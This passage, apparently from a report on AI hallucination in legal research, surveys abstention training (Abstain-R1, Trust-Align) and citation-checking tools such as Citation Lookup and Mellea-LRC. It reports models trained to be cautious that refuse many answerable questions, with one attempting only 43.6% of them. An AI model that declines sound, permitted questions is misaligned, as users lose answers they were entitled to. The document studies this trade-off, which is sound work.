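A model can be trained to decide when to decline. *Abstain-R1* (2026) trains a model to refuse an unanswerable question first, then identify the missing information or ask for it. About half of the initial training examples were answerable, to discourage the model from always refusing. The reinforcement learning took roughly 20 hours on A100 graphics chips for a model with 3 billion weights, which is a small amount of computation.

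Refusing sound questions is a more serious problem. Thakur and colleagues tested *Abstain-R1*'s model and two from another project, Trust-Align, on the Minecraft questions. The smaller Trust-Align model declined 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built on, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Some of those refusals were reasonable, because the search had missed the key passage for 9% of the answerable questions. The other two trained models also declined more questions of both kinds. All three offered roughly the same trade-off between caution and usefulness as untrained models.

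Joren and colleagues found something similar when they trained models on examples with "I don't know" as the answer. One model, Mistral, abstained more often but gave fewer right answers, and the trained models generally still answered wrongly more often than they abstained.

Chen and colleagues suggest that if training rewards right answers and penalises wrong ones, the model learns which facts it has memorised, whatever passages it has received. It may then answer a familiar question without evidence in the passages and decline an unfamiliar one that the passages answer. Developers also have to repeat the training for each new model, and customers often can't train a commercial model this way.

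Training usually fixes one level of caution, but a lawyer preparing a filing needs more caution than a student looking for ideas. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a way to train one model to follow a confidence target that the user puts in the prompt. This applies the decision rule directly, since a target of 75% corresponds to a penalty of 3 for a wrong answer. Users can then control the trade-off, but a model given a high target will still decline some questions it would have answered correctly.

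### Checking citations after the answer

A system can also let the model answer and then check its citations. A false alarm does less harm here, because a person can look up the flagged source and keep the answer.

The Free Law Project, an American non-profit, offers a free tool called Citation Lookup that finds the case a legal citation refers to. Hicks explains that the public version checks one citation at a time, and developers can check a whole brief against more than 18 million citations. The tool would catch an invented case like *Varghese*. It may also flag a real case if the citation contains a typing error or the case is missing from the collection.

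The lookup doesn't show whether a real case supports the point, so a citation to *Robers v. United States* would pass even though Westlaw's AI tool got the case's holding backwards. Hicks recommends "a careful read of the cited case" for this kind of mistake.

Georgia Tech's *Researchers Create Tool to Detect AI-Hallucinated Legal Citations* (2026) describes Mellea-LRC, a newer tool that tries to automate some of that reading. It extracts the case citations from a document, then checks that each is authentic and supports the text. The developers tested it on 26 court filings that contained falsified citations, and it can process a document in about eight minutes. The announcement gives no figures for how many bad citations the tool caught or how many good ones it wrongly flagged. Judging whether a case supports the text is the harder task, and RefChecker missed most of the contradictions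 in legal answers.

Bhavsar and colleagues built the check into the system, using a controller that rejects any citation to a source it didn't retrieve in that session. The controller is also designed to link each claim to a supporting passage or abstain. This makes invented references much less likely, but the system's citations matched the expected ones only moderately, with an F1 score of 0.52.

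A cited case can be real and accurately described but no longer good law. Detecting this requires a citator. Commercial citators require a subscription, and the Free Law Project is still building a free one. Hicks also cites research in which even the strongest models sometimes dropped good arguments or conceded points their client didn't need to give up. Checking citations won't reveal that a brief omits a good argument or concedes too much.
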